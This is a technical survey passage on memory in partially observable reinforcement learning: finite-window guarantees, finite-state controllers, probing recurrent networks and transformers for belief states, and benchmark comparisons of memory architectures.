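Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, use a condition that guarantees stability at a known speed. The condition relies on the Dobrushin coefficient, which measures how much the outcomes from different states overlap. For a table of probabilities, the coefficient is the lowest sum over all pairs of rows, where each pair's sum adds up the smaller entry in each column. Their example has the rows (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (0, 1/2, 1/2) and (3/4, 0, 1/4). The sums are 2/3, 7/12 and 1/4, so the coefficient is 1/4. The coefficient ranges from 0, when some pair of rows has no outcome in common, to 1, when all rows are identical.

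Let *M* be the lowest coefficient of the transition probabilities under any action, and *K* the coefficient of the observation probabilities. Define

α = (1 − M)(2 − K)

On a scale where total disagreement is 1, the expected distance between the two beliefs after *n* steps is at most αⁿ. The incorrect starting belief must give some probability to every state that is possible under the correct one, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. With α = 0.8, the expected distance after 20 steps is at most 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012.

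The first factor in α measures how strongly the next state depends on the current one. If the dependence is weak, an error about the past soon stops mattering. When *M* exceeds one half, α is below 1 for any sensor. The second factor allows for observations that widen the gap, and it is larger for accurate sensors than for poor ones. In one of Kara and Yüksel's examples, noise affects both an object's movement and a sensor with two possible readings. Oddly, the steadier the movement, the noisier the sensor has to be for α to stay below 1.

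A good sensor does not actually make an agent's old errors last longer. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the two-state world above, α is about 1.76, yet the expected gap in the example fell by more than two thirds. Kara and Yüksel describe a separate line of work that derives stability from informative observations. Its theorems usually show that the disagreement eventually disappears, but not how fast.

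### Guarantees for finite windows

Filter stability explains why an agent can often manage with a window of its last *N* steps. The agent can assume some fixed belief for the moment before the window and update it by Bayes' rule, using the actions and observations in the window. The assumed belief will usually be wrong, but if the filter is stable and the window is long enough, the error nearly disappears by the present step.

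Kara and Yüksel (2020) planned with a known model and proved that the loss from using a window falls in proportion to αᴺ. However, their main theorem requires a small discount factor. With the constants the paper derives, the factor must be below 0.2, so a reward two steps away counts for less than 4% of an immediate one.

*Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs* (Kara and Yüksel, 2021) removes this restriction and deals with agents that don't know the model. Q-learning estimates the long-run value of each action by trial and error, normally for each state of the world. Here the agent treats each possible window as a state. A window is not generally an information state, but Kara and Yüksel prove that the estimates still converge if the agent tries every action in every window infinitely often, its learning steps shrink at a suitable rate, and the hidden state settles into a single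 long-run distribution while the agent explores. The agent learns the values for a simplified world in which the belief before each window is always that long-run distribution.

If the number of states is finite, every state is reachable during exploration and α is below 1, the expected loss is at most

4Cαᴺ / (1 − γ)²

where *C* is the largest cost of a single step. The guarantee counts costs only from the moment the first window is full. With α = 0.8, a window of 20 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is about 461*C*. If costs lie between 0 and *C*, no policy can do worse than the best one by more than 100*C*, so the bound is again uninformative.

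In theory, a longer window solves this, because the bound shrinks by a fifth with every added step and falls below *C* at 48 steps. But even with two actions and two observations, there are about 2 trillion possible windows of 20 steps and more than 10²⁹ of 48 steps. The agent would have to learn a value for each, so a window long enough to bring the bound below *C* can be far too long to learn from.

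Kara and Yüksel tested the method on the problem of when to repair a machine whose condition the agent observes with errors. They ran three versions with a discount factor of 0.8. The extra cost of using a window fell as the window grew in all three, including the two where α was above 1 and the exponential bound did not apply.

Jordan and Kamgarpour study how much experience a finite-window agent needs. Their agent acts at random for *T* steps, counts how often each window follows another, and then plans with the resulting table. For a fixed window length, the data needed grow as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error in the estimated probabilities. This is the best possible rate even for agents that see the full state. Halving the error takes four times as much data, compared with sixteen times as much under the earlier results they cite. More data cannot remove the remaining loss, which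 comes from the window itself.

The theorem assumes that every state can follow every other state in a single step with at least some minimum probability, and that every observation has at least some minimum probability in every state. Multiplying these two minimums by the number of states gives a forgetting rate ρ, and the loss due to a window of *m* observations is at most 4(1 − ρ)^(m − 1)/(1 − γ)². In the paper's two-state world, ρ is 0.0025. The theorem covers only values of ε of at least 2(1 − ρ)^(m − 1), which is 1.98 for *m* = 5. That value is meaningless because ε is an error in a probability, which can't exceed 1. Lowering this limit to 0.1 would require a window of about 1,200 steps and, by the theorem's formula, more than 10^4,900 steps of data. In the simulation, agents with windows of one to five steps learned policies close to the best for their window length, and longer windows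 allowed better policies.

The proof also relies on a stronger form of filter stability, in which every possible observation brings any two beliefs closer together. This fails in the paper's own test world, where the probe moved two beliefs from 9 points apart to 15. A guarantee of this type probably still holds with different constants. *Refined Bounds on Near Optimality Finite Window Policies in POMDPs* (Demirci, Kara and Yüksel, 2024) shows that when the hidden state mixes well enough, the disagreement falls geometrically with the window length for every sequence of observations. It compares beliefs by the ratios of their probabilities (the Hilbert metric) instead of by the differences.

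### A cue shown only once

The T-maze is the standard case in which old information never stops mattering. A sign at the start shows whether the reward will be on the left or the right. The agent then walks down a corridor of identical cells to a junction, where it has to turn the way the sign pointed. If the corridor takes 50 steps, a window of 40 steps no longer contains the sign when the agent reaches the junction. If both signs are equally common, the aliasing bound implies that the agent then turns the wrong way at least half the time. It would do no worse with a window of one step. Once the window is long enough to include the sign, the agent can turn correctly every time.

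Filter stability fails completely here. Suppose one observer starts 90% sure that the sign pointed left and another only 10% sure, and neither sees it. Nothing in the corridor gives evidence about the sign, so they are still 80 percentage points apart at the junction. In the formula, *M* is 0 because a run with a left sign never turns into a run with a right sign, so α can't fall below 1.

The assumptions behind the finite-window guarantees exclude such cases. In the maze, Jordan and Kamgarpour's condition would require some chance at every step that the reward moves to the other arm. They acknowledge that a guarantee seems hopeless without some kind of forgetting, because important information may lie arbitrarily far back. A standing rule that a user gives only once can be such information.

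A window of recent observations can work well if the cue is repeated, even unreliably. Suppose each cell of a very long corridor has an arrow that points the right way 60% of the time, independently of the others. An agent that follows the majority of the last 21 arrows turns correctly about 83% of the time, and one that uses the last 101 does so about 98% of the time. The exponential bound is useless here, since the reward still never changes sides and α is 1.2, but the window works because the observations keep supplying the information.

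### Finite-state controllers

In the original T-maze, a window has to store 50 steps to preserve one bit. A finite-state controller can store that bit directly. It consists of a fixed set of memory states, a rule for choosing an action in each state, and a rule for moving between states after each action and observation. A controller for the T-maze can have one memory state for "left" and one for "right". When the agent sees the sign, the controller enters the matching state and stays there until the junction, however long the corridor is, and the agent then turns in that direction. The tiger counter with five values is also a finite-state controller.

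A given controller's performance is easy to compute if the model is known. Sinha and Mahajan explain that the hidden state and the memory state together form an ordinary Markov process, even though neither does alone. The value of each pair is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the pairs that may follow. For the tiger counter, this gives ten linear equations, one for each pairing of the two tiger positions with the five counts.

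Finding the best controller is much harder. A common method starts with some controller and adjusts its action probabilities to increase the expected reward. This may end at a controller that no small change can improve, even though a very different one would do better. In the T-maze, for instance, the agent gains reward only by both remembering the sign and using that memory at the junction, so adding just one of these doesn't help.

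### Random and time-varying actions

If an agent's memory is an information state, some fixed rule that assigns one action to each memory state is as good as any other policy. This is no longer true when the memory is too small.

Suppose a machine has two settings, A and B, that look the same to the agent. In setting A, the left button earns the agent 1 point and switches the machine to B. In B, the right button earns 1 point and switches it back to A. The wrong button loses the agent 1 point and leaves the setting unchanged. The machine starts in A, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent remembers nothing.

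| Policy | Expected discounted reward |
|---|---|
| Always press right | −10 |
| Always press left | −8 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 0 |
| Press left on odd steps and right on even steps | 10 |

An agent that always presses left earns a point once and then stays in setting B, where left is wrong. Choosing by coin toss gets it out. This is consistent with the aliasing bound, under which randomising never helps, because that bound treats how often the agent faces each situation as fixed. Here, the agent's policy determines how often the machine is in A or B.

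Alternating works best, but it requires the agent to know whether the step number is odd or even. A time-varying policy effectively gives the agent a clock, which is extra memory. A controller with two memory states, one for each button, could also alternate.

Sinha and Mahajan give an example in which a clock helps and randomness does not. An agent moves along an endless row of cells. In each cell, one of two actions earns 1 point and moves the agent to the next cell, while the other loses 1 point and returns the agent to the first cell. One action is right in cells 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, with gaps that grow by one each time, and the other is right everywhere else. The agent sees only the colour of its cell, which many cells share. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best fixed rule based on colour earns about 4.0. Simulations suggest that randomising adds almost nothing. A timetable that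 lists the right action for each step earns 10, the maximum.

They also prove that an agent with a clock never needs to randomise. Each combination of step number and memory state occurs at most once in a run, so the agent could toss all its coins before it starts. This amounts to choosing a timetable at random, and at least one of the possible timetables must be as good as the average. Without a clock, the same memory state can come up many times, so tossing a new coin each time is different from tossing one at the start and can be better than any fixed choice.

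Forgetting also makes it harder to find a good policy. An agent that forgets resembles a team whose members act one after another without sharing everything they know. Sinha and Mahajan point out that finding the best policy for such an agent is a problem in decentralised control, the theory of how to coordinate decision-makers who have different information. The usual methods for a single agent with perfect recall don't apply directly.

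### Rare histories with high costs

Most of these guarantees limit the average loss. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the largest possible loss is 100. A guarantee that the expected loss is at most 1 then allows a loss of 100 in 1% of histories and no loss in the rest.

Kara and Yüksel work with averages because a guarantee for every history would require beliefs to converge even after highly unlikely observations, and in general they don't. They also suggest that a designer can leave very improbable windows out of the model to save computation. This hardly affects the average cost, but it may remove the windows that contain a rare warning.

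The result of Demirci and colleagues holds for every history, but only if the hidden state mixes. It therefore doesn't cover a fact that stays true throughout the run and that the agent observes only once.

A designer can also include the cost of a rare accident in the problem. If this raises the largest cost from 1 to 10,000, the finite-window bound grows by the same factor. With α = 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.99, the window needed to keep the bound below 1 grows from 48 steps to 89. The new window is less than twice as long, but a table of all possible windows would be far larger. This approach also requires the designer to have thought of the accident beforehand and the filter to be stable.

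When the filter is not stable, an agent can have a high average score and still fail completely in rare but important cases. Suppose the right arm of a T-maze normally gives 1 point and the left arm always gives 0.5. In 1% of runs, a warning light at the start indicates that the right arm is dangerous, and entering it then loses 1 point. An agent that remembers the light averages 0.995 points per run. An agent whose window is too short to include the light does best by always turning right. It averages 0.98 points, or 98.5% of the best possible score, even though it enters the dangerous arm in every run with a warning.

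## Experiments where the correct belief can be computed

Researchers have looked inside trained networks to learn whether an agent's memory holds facts that matter only in rare cases, because its average score can't show this. They build a world small enough for a computer to calculate the correct belief after any history, and train a network there without showing it the belief. They then record the network's activations, the numbers its internal units produce as it runs, and test whether they can recover the belief from them. They usually use a probe, a simple model trained to predict one quantity, such as the probability of a hidden state, from the activations.

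### Recurrent networks trained on reward

Lambrechts and colleagues studied Q-learning with recurrent networks, which estimate the value of each action from the hidden vector instead of from a fixed window. The agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate.

One of the two test worlds is the T-maze, which has a corridor of 50 or 100 steps and a treasure worth 4 points. The agent loses 0.1 points for walking into a wall or choosing the wrong arm. In a harder version, 30% of its moves go in a random direction. The other world, Mountain Hike, puts the agent on a mountain. It observes only a noisy reading of its altitude and earns more the higher it stands. In the "varying" version, it also doesn't know which way it is facing.

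Bayes' rule gives the exact belief in the mazes. Positions on the mountain are continuous, so Lambrechts and colleagues approximated the belief there with a particle filter, which moves a set of sampled positions after each action and reweights them after each observation.

They trained five types of recurrent network, four times each, and estimated the mutual information between the hidden vector and the belief. Mutual information measures how much knowing one reveals about the other, in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. They then compared the mutual information with the return, which is the total discounted reward.

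| World | Linear correlation with return | Rank correlation with return |
|---|---|---|
| T-maze, 50 steps | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-maze, 100 steps | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| T-maze, 50 steps, random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Varying Mountain Hike | 0.60 | 0.62 |

In the mazes without random moves, no network with less than about 5 bits of mutual information reached the maximum return. The correlations pool measurements from the whole of training, when mutual information and return both tend to rise, so some of the relationship may only reflect time spent training. But the types of network that earned less also tended to have less mutual information at the same stage of training.

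A total in bits doesn't show which facts a network has kept. In the 50-step maze, the agent can be in any of 51 cells with either sign, and the best policy visits these 102 states equally often, so complete knowledge of the state amounts to log₂ 102, or 6.67 bits. The best networks reached an estimated 6.5 bits. Of the 6.67 bits, 5.67 concern the agent's position and only one concerns the sign. A network could therefore have 5.67 bits of information about the belief and still turn the wrong way half the time.

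The agent doesn't need to remember its position to act well, because it can see when it reaches the junction. But Q-learning also requires the network to predict the reward correctly. With the discount factor of 0.98 that Lambrechts and colleagues used, the treasure is worth about 1.46 points at the start of the corridor and 4 at the junction. The need to predict this changing value probably explains why the networks stored much more than the sign.

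Rare facts contribute even less to the total. A warning light that comes on in 1% of runs carries 0.08 bits. The estimates for the best networks were 0.17 bits below the maximum, so such a total could not show whether a network had remembered the light. A researcher would have to measure information about the light separately.

### Loss of information that does not affect reward

A memory can discard anything irrelevant to reward and still support the best policy, but training won't necessarily make it do so. Lambrechts and colleagues tested this by adding one or four variables that drifted at random, had no effect on the task and appeared in the agent's observations with some noise. They then measured the memory's mutual information with the relevant and irrelevant parts of the belief separately.

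As training went on, the information in the network's memory about the relevant variables generally rose, and the information about the irrelevant ones fell. Both trends continued long after the agent had found the best policy. In the T-maze, one type of network was an exception. Its information about the irrelevant variables didn't fall, and when there were four such variables, it also failed to learn the task well.

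The loss was only partial. With four drifting variables in the T-maze, the networks Lambrechts and colleagues examined most closely still carried more information about those irrelevant variables than about the maze, because there was much more to know about the variables.

The evidence that networks lose information is also weaker than the evidence that they gain it. To estimate mutual information, Lambrechts and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish real pairs of hidden vector and belief from mismatched ones. This method is meant to give a lower bound, because a better network might detect a connection that this one missed. In the simple maze, the estimate came close to the known maximum, so it can have missed very little. No such check exists for the drifting variables. A falling estimate could mean that the information is gone, or that the hidden vector now holds it in a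 form that is harder to extract. The first explanation seems more likely, because the estimate for the maze rose in the same networks.

Lambrechts and colleagues also tested one type of network on histories its own policy would rarely produce, by making the agent choose some or all of its actions at random. Training still increased the information the hidden vector carried about the belief, even when every action was random, but the vector carried less of it as the actions became more random. A memory may therefore be least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where its designer has seen the least of the agent's behavior.

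### Comparison with optimal agents

Mikulik and colleagues compared trained networks with agents that follow Bayes' rule. They used meta-training, in which every episode presents a new problem from the same family, such as a coin whose bias the network has to work out during the episode. In ten of their 14 tasks the network made predictions, and in the other four, which were two-armed bandits, it chose between the arms. Each episode lasted 20 steps.

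The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents. To compare their memories, Mikulik and colleagues trained another network to translate each hidden state into the corresponding state of the optimal agent, such as its counts of successes and failures. They then checked whether the optimal agent, starting from the translated state, would produce the same output as the original network. They also translated in the opposite direction.

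Translating from the network to the optimal agent worked well, but the reverse was sometimes inaccurate. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks remembered more than they needed. The optimal agent has the same counts after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, but a network may be in a different state after each sequence, and the counts alone can't show which. The training did not penalise the network for keeping this extra detail.

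They also found that the states of untrained networks were often about as easy to translate as those of trained ones. They attribute this to a reservoir effect. A large recurrent network with random connections tends to give every input sequence its own pattern of activity, and a flexible enough translator can recover almost anything from that pattern. Reading a belief from a network is therefore weak evidence that the network learned to compute it, unless the researcher also tests an untrained network for comparison.

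*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) repeated this comparison on a two-armed bandit, using agents with an added module trained to make predictions. Their internal states matched the optimal beliefs more closely, in both directions, than those of agents trained without the module. Training on reward alone can apparently produce good behaviour even when the internal states match the optimal beliefs less closely than they could.

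Neuroscientists have a related theory about the brain. *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026) describes dopamine as encoding "belief-like" errors in predicting reward, citing Hennig and colleagues (2023) among others.

### The geometry of beliefs in transformers

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, usually learn to predict the next item in a sequence rather than to maximise reward. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) asked whether such training also produces beliefs. Their main test used a process with three hidden states. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits A, B or C. Each state emits its own letter with probability 0.85 and each of the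 other two letters with probability 0.075.

An observer who has seen nothing gives each state a probability of 1/3. The belief then changes as follows.

| Letters seen | State 1 (letter A) | State 2 (letter B) | State 3 (letter C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

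The order of the letters matters here, unlike the order of the sounds in the tiger problem, because the hidden state may change between letters and the latest letter is the best guide to it.

Since the three probabilities add up to one, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state. When an A arrives, Bayes' rule moves every point toward the first corner, and the whole triangle maps to a smaller one with about 35% of the original area. However unlikely state 1 was before, its probability is now at least 0.374. The same is true of the other letters and their states, so after the first letter no belief can lie in the middle of the triangle, where all three probabilities are below 0.374.

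The next letter moves this empty region along with everything else, so each of the three smaller triangles contains a smaller, distorted copy of it. Each further letter adds even smaller copies. The resulting set of beliefs is a fractal, a shape that contains smaller versions of itself.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on such sequences, with up to 10 letters in its context. At each letter, the transformer's layers read from and add to a list of 64 numbers, known as the residual stream. A linear probe, which can only multiply these numbers by fixed weights and add them up, recovered the beliefs accurately enough to redraw the fractal, even when the researchers fitted it on 20% of the sequences and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the fractal collapsed to a point at the centre, so the probe had not simply imposed the shape on the data.

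This process is an easy test in one respect, because the correct next-letter probabilities determine the entire belief. The probability that the next letter is A is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of state 1, and the same formula holds for the other letters and their corresponding states. A network that predicts well must therefore in effect compute the belief.

A second process provides a harder test. It repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. Someone who knows that a new group of three is about to start and someone who has just seen the first bit of a group both give the next bit an even chance of being 1, but they give different probabilities to longer sequences. An observer of this process can hold 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit.

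The transformer represented these beliefs differently. Shai and colleagues used the probe to recover the beliefs and measured the distance between every pair. These distances closely matched those between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but were a much poorer match for those between the next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). They suggest this is because a difference between two histories can affect a later bit even if it doesn't affect the next one, so a network that discarded it would eventually predict worse.

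A network trained to predict should therefore keep some information that a network trained on reward can drop. The drifting variables in the T-maze experiment had no effect on reward, but a good predictor would have to track them because their past readings help predict the next ones. Under either kind of training, a network can drop a fact that affects neither later observations nor reward, such as whether the person is in the corridor in the extended tiger problem.

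### How attention approximates Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule updates a belief one item at a time, whereas a transformer processes all the items in its context in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) uses the same family of three-state processes to study how a single-layer transformer handles this difference.

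The first of the layer's two stages, attention, lets the network combine information from earlier positions. Piotrowski and colleagues found that attention starts from the belief of an observer who has seen nothing and adds a separate correction for each letter. Each correction shrinks by the same factor for every step back. If the hidden state moves to each of the other states with probability *x*, this factor is 1 − 3*x*. With *x* = 0.15, a letter's influence falls to 55% after one step and about 30% after two.

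Under Bayes' rule, the effect of a letter depends on what the observer already believes. In the table above, the first A raises the probability of state 1 by 52 percentage points, and the second by only 12. Attention instead adds a separate correction for each letter, which does not depend on the current belief. The resulting points also form a fractal, but it is visibly different from the one formed by the true beliefs. The second stage of the layer, which works on each position separately, then stretches and compresses this shape until it closely matches the correct one.

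The theory also predicted that a transformer with only one attention unit, or head, would fail when *x* exceeds 1/3. The hidden state then changes so often that evidence for a state now is evidence against it one step later. The factor 1 − 3*x* is negative in this range, but attention weights can't be negative. The one-head transformer learned an incomplete version of the beliefs and predicted worse. With a second head, the network could use one head to add positive corrections and the other to subtract, and it recovered the right pattern.

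These results concern what a transformer computes from a history that is still in its context. At each new letter, it can attend to the earlier ones, so it doesn't have to carry a belief forward in a fixed amount of memory as a recurrent network does. Finding an accurate belief in a transformer is therefore no evidence that it retains any information once the original text has left the context.

### Changing a belief inside a network

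Shai and colleagues did not test whether their transformer used the beliefs they found. A probe could pick up a quantity that has no effect on the output. To find out, one has to change the activations and see whether the output changes as it should.

*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) studies a transformer that observes two simulated agents. Each agent has a hidden state, and its output is the other's input. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that if an observer starts with independent beliefs about the two agents and sees both outputs, those beliefs stay independent. The observer can therefore keep a separate, small belief about each agent instead of one large belief about every combination of their states.

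Linear probes recovered both beliefs almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.99. As in the work of Mikulik and colleagues, however, probes could already decode the untrained network fairly well. In one version of the experiment, R² was at least 0.83 before training. The sequences had only eight steps, and even random connections preserve much of the information in so short an input. The baseline for the final result in this set-up is therefore 0.83 rather than zero.

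Ehrlich and colleagues got stronger evidence by intervening on the activations. They replaced the part that carried the belief about one agent with the belief that a different sequence would have produced, then compared the transformer's next prediction with the one that Bayes' rule gives for the altered belief. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between no effect and exactly the right effect. When they mixed the old and new beliefs, the predictions fell in between.

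So the network does use these beliefs when it predicts, but the same method failed to steer the predictions effectively for some other processes. The edits also changed only the transformer's predictions of what the simulated agents will do, since it takes no actions of its own.

The experiments also give evidence about how much memory a belief needs. For five agents that pass messages round a ring, a belief about every combination of their states needs 59,048 numbers, while separate beliefs about each agent need 40 in total. In networks trained on three to five such agents, the activations varied along almost exactly as many main directions as the separate beliefs did. Beliefs about every combination would have needed 2.5 to 11 times as many directions.

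This compactness depends on the observer seeing everything. When Ehrlich and colleagues hid one agent's outputs in another process, the beliefs about the two agents became entangled, and the correct belief needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8. The trained networks also used more dimensions, 27 on average instead of 16. An observer that sees less may therefore need a larger memory.

### Beliefs that a probe can miss

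A network can represent a belief that a probe fails to find. In the process with the third bit, Shai and colleagues could not recover the beliefs well from any single layer of the transformer, but they could by combining the activations of all layers. If they had examined only the last layer, they might have concluded that the network had discarded most of the distinctions between beliefs.

A network can also hold the information in a form that a linear probe can't read. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights for the same process. It predicts perfectly, but its activations don't represent the beliefs linearly. Good prediction therefore doesn't require the linear code that training produced in their own network.

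Probing for the wrong quantity causes a different error. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) points out that a belief with one peak and a belief with two symmetrical peaks, like the office robot's belief about its floor, can have similar averages and spreads but call for entirely different actions. A probe for the average position could be very accurate and still give nearly the same reading for both.

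All of these experiments depend on knowing the correct belief. The processes that Shai and colleagues used have three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. For ordinary language, no one can list the hidden states or compute the correct belief over them. Shai and colleagues expect that this belief would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a transformer would have to compress it, and no one yet knows what the compression would keep. Researchers can still probe a language model for a particular fact, such as whether the user has forbidden deleting files, but only if they already know to look for it.

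## Benchmark comparisons of learned memories

Researchers can't compute the correct belief in most tasks larger than toy problems, so they compare memories by how much reward agents earn with them. An agent can score low even if its memory is large enough, because the network may never learn to store a fact it has room for.

### Learning a memory from reward

Backpropagation through time trains a recurrent network's update rule by measuring errors in the agent's value estimates or choices, then working backwards through the run to find how a small change in each parameter would have reduced them. If an error at step 50 depends on what the agent stored at step 1, the correction passes back through 49 updates, each of which multiplies it by some factor. With a typical factor of 0.9, only about 0.6% of the correction reaches step 1, while with 1.1 it grows more than a hundredfold and makes training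 unstable.

Many training programs also cut the calculation off after a fixed number of steps to save computer memory. If the cut-off is 20 steps and the T-maze has a 50-step corridor, an error at the junction never affects how the network learns to handle the sign. The network may have hundreds of numbers in which to store this one bit, but training does not teach it to do so.

In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such a cut. Their agent keeps up to 32 recent steps in full, then rewrites a summary of fixed size and clears the rest. In one task, CountRecall, the agent is dealt 104 cards from four categories and must say at every step how many cards of one category have appeared. It answered 98.9% of the questions correctly when corrections could pass back through every rewrite, and 91.4% when the researchers blocked them at each rewrite.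 Without a summary, it answered 68.0% correctly. The agent therefore learned to use the summary even when later errors could not train it to write a better one.

Exploration can also fail. In RockSample, an agent on a grid must collect good rocks, avoid bad ones and then leave. It can test rocks with a sensor that is less reliable at a distance. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary agents on the larger version quickly learned to leave at once for a reward of 10 points and never improved. An agent that always leaves at once never learns how useful sensor readings are, so it has no reason to remember them.

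### Memory length and credit assignment

A third difficulty is delayed credit. An action may pay off only hundreds of steps later, and the agent has to work out which of its many actions deserves the credit. Tests of memory often test this as well. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, separated the two with these definitions:

- The memory length of a policy is the smallest number of recent steps that determines its actions.
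- The credit assignment length at a given point is the smallest number of future steps over which the best action earns strictly more than every worse one. For a whole task, it is the largest such number that the best policy meets.

If the only reward comes at the end of a run of T steps, the credit assignment length is T, because the first action doesn't affect reward until then. Ni and colleagues estimated the memory and credit assignment lengths of about 30 existing tasks and found that many designed to test one also test the other. For example, the T-maze of Lambrechts and colleagues requires both long memory and long credit assignment.

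They therefore built two new T-mazes. In the passive one, the agent starts at the sign and receives a small penalty whenever it falls behind schedule on its way to the junction. Because every wrong move in the corridor is penalized immediately, the credit assignment length is 1, while the memory length is the whole run. In the active one, the agent starts one step to the right of the sign and must first go left to read it. The benefit of that first step comes only at the junction, so both lengths equal the whole run.

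In the passive maze, transformers solved every length from 50 to 1,500 steps. LSTMs, recurrent networks with gates that control what they store and erase, began to fail at 250. In the active maze, both failed at 250. The transformers could recall a sign over that distance in the passive maze, and they were reaching the junction in the active one, so they probably failed because they never learned to credit the first step. Extra layers helped with credit assignment lengths up to about 100 but not longer ones, and four layers did no better than two.

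The transformers' context covered the entire run, so their success shows that a network can learn to find one useful observation among 1,500, but not that a bounded memory would retain it. The failure in the active maze may matter more for safety, because checking the rules before a long job is also an early action whose benefit appears much later.

### What each architecture can track

LSTMs and the simpler gated recurrent units, or GRUs, change their memory through a nonlinear function at each step. Transformers keep the items in their context and combine them in parallel. State-space models and linear recurrent networks are a middle course, with a simple memory update and nonlinear layers around it. In one unit of such a network, the update is

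z′ = cz + wo

where *c* and *w* are numbers that don't depend on the input. An observation from *k* steps ago then has its weight multiplied by *c* to the power *k*. After 100 steps, 37% of it is left if *c* is 0.99 and 90% if *c* is 0.999. A designer can start *c* close to 1, which also keeps the training signal from vanishing. The linear recurrent unit, or LRU, is a widely used version.

In *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs*, Lu, Shi and colleagues (2024) asked whether transformers can compute what a POMDP may require, even with plenty of data. They used regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise. Any regular language can become a POMDP in which the agent sees a string one symbol at a time, then an end marker, and earns a reward for correctly saying whether the string belongs to the language. An algorithm that can solve every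 POMDP can therefore recognise every regular language.

In parity, the simplest hard case, the agent sees a string of 0s and 1s and has to say whether the number of 1s is even. A finite-state controller needs only two memory states and switches between them at each 1. If the symbols are random, an agent that misses even one can do no better than guess.

A transformer's attention takes a weighted average over the *n* symbols in its context. Lu and colleagues use an earlier result that changing one symbol changes the transformer's final output by at most K/n, where K depends on its weights. But changing one symbol always reverses the correct answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, the true value of answering "even" is therefore 1 for one of the two strings and 0 for the other. If the part of the agent that turns the transformer's output into values is Lipschitz, meaning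 that it magnifies differences by at most a fixed factor, the two estimates differ by at most K′/n for some constant K′. At least one estimate must then be wrong by at least (1 − K′/n)/2. For long strings, this lower bound approaches one half, the error of an agent that always estimates 0.5.

An agent that picks the answer with the higher estimated value could still answer correctly, since it needs only a tiny difference in the right direction. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have constructed a transformer that recognises parity in this way. The theorem rules out accurate values for strings of every length, but leaves open whether a transformer can learn parity up to some fixed length.

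A second theorem does cover fixed lengths, but for harder languages. A transformer's fixed number of layers limits it to a fixed number of successive operations, while some regular languages seem to need more operations as the strings get longer. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, any transformer with a fixed number of layers, limited numerical precision and a width that grows only polynomially with string length must fail on these languages at some length. Lu and colleagues know of no existing POMDP with discrete states that corresponds to such a language, so the theorem can't explain transformers' benchmark scores so far.

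The parity experiments agree with the theory. With strings of 25 symbols, the internal states of an LSTM and an LRU formed groups that matched the correct parity. The transformer's states varied almost entirely with the latest symbol. It did the whole computation at the end marker, and its final reward was lower.

Lu and colleagues also tested simulated robots that could observe either their positions or their velocities, but not both. On a normalised scale, the LRU averaged 88.2, the LSTM 74.6 and the transformer 39.3, although the three were close when the robots could observe everything. Lu and colleagues take this as support for their theory, but that seems doubtful. According to Ni and colleagues, the position-only tasks need a memory of just two steps, because two successive positions reveal the velocity, so parity over long strings has little bearing on them. The better explanation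 is probably that transformers need more training data than LSTMs, as Ni and colleagues found on most of these tasks. The LSTM also scored below the transformer on three of the eight tasks, so the averages don't show that recurrence is better in general.

### Scores on memory suites

*POPGym* (2023) is a suite of 15 partially observable environments, each with at least three difficulty levels, used to compare 13 kinds of memory. According to *Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory* (2023), a GRU did best in the original comparison. Newer architectures have not clearly outperformed it. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) compared a GRU, a transformer and a state-space model in agents that have to perform new tasks without further training, and the GRU again did best. According to *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*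 (2026), transformers have had a more modest effect on reinforcement learning than on supervised learning, while linear recurrent networks have produced strong results.

These rankings suggest that the networks learn what to remember. Wang, He and Jin (2026) tested this in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* by freezing the recurrent part at its random starting values and training only the layers around it.

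| Suite | LRU, trained | LRU, frozen | GRU, trained | GRU, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPGym, 18 settings | 0.458 | 0.464 | about 0.435 | 0.386 |
| POPGym Arcade, 4 tasks with images | 0.624 | 0.694 | 0.676 | 0.643 |
| Robot control, 7 settings | 831.9 | 791.8 | 842.8 | 772.9 |

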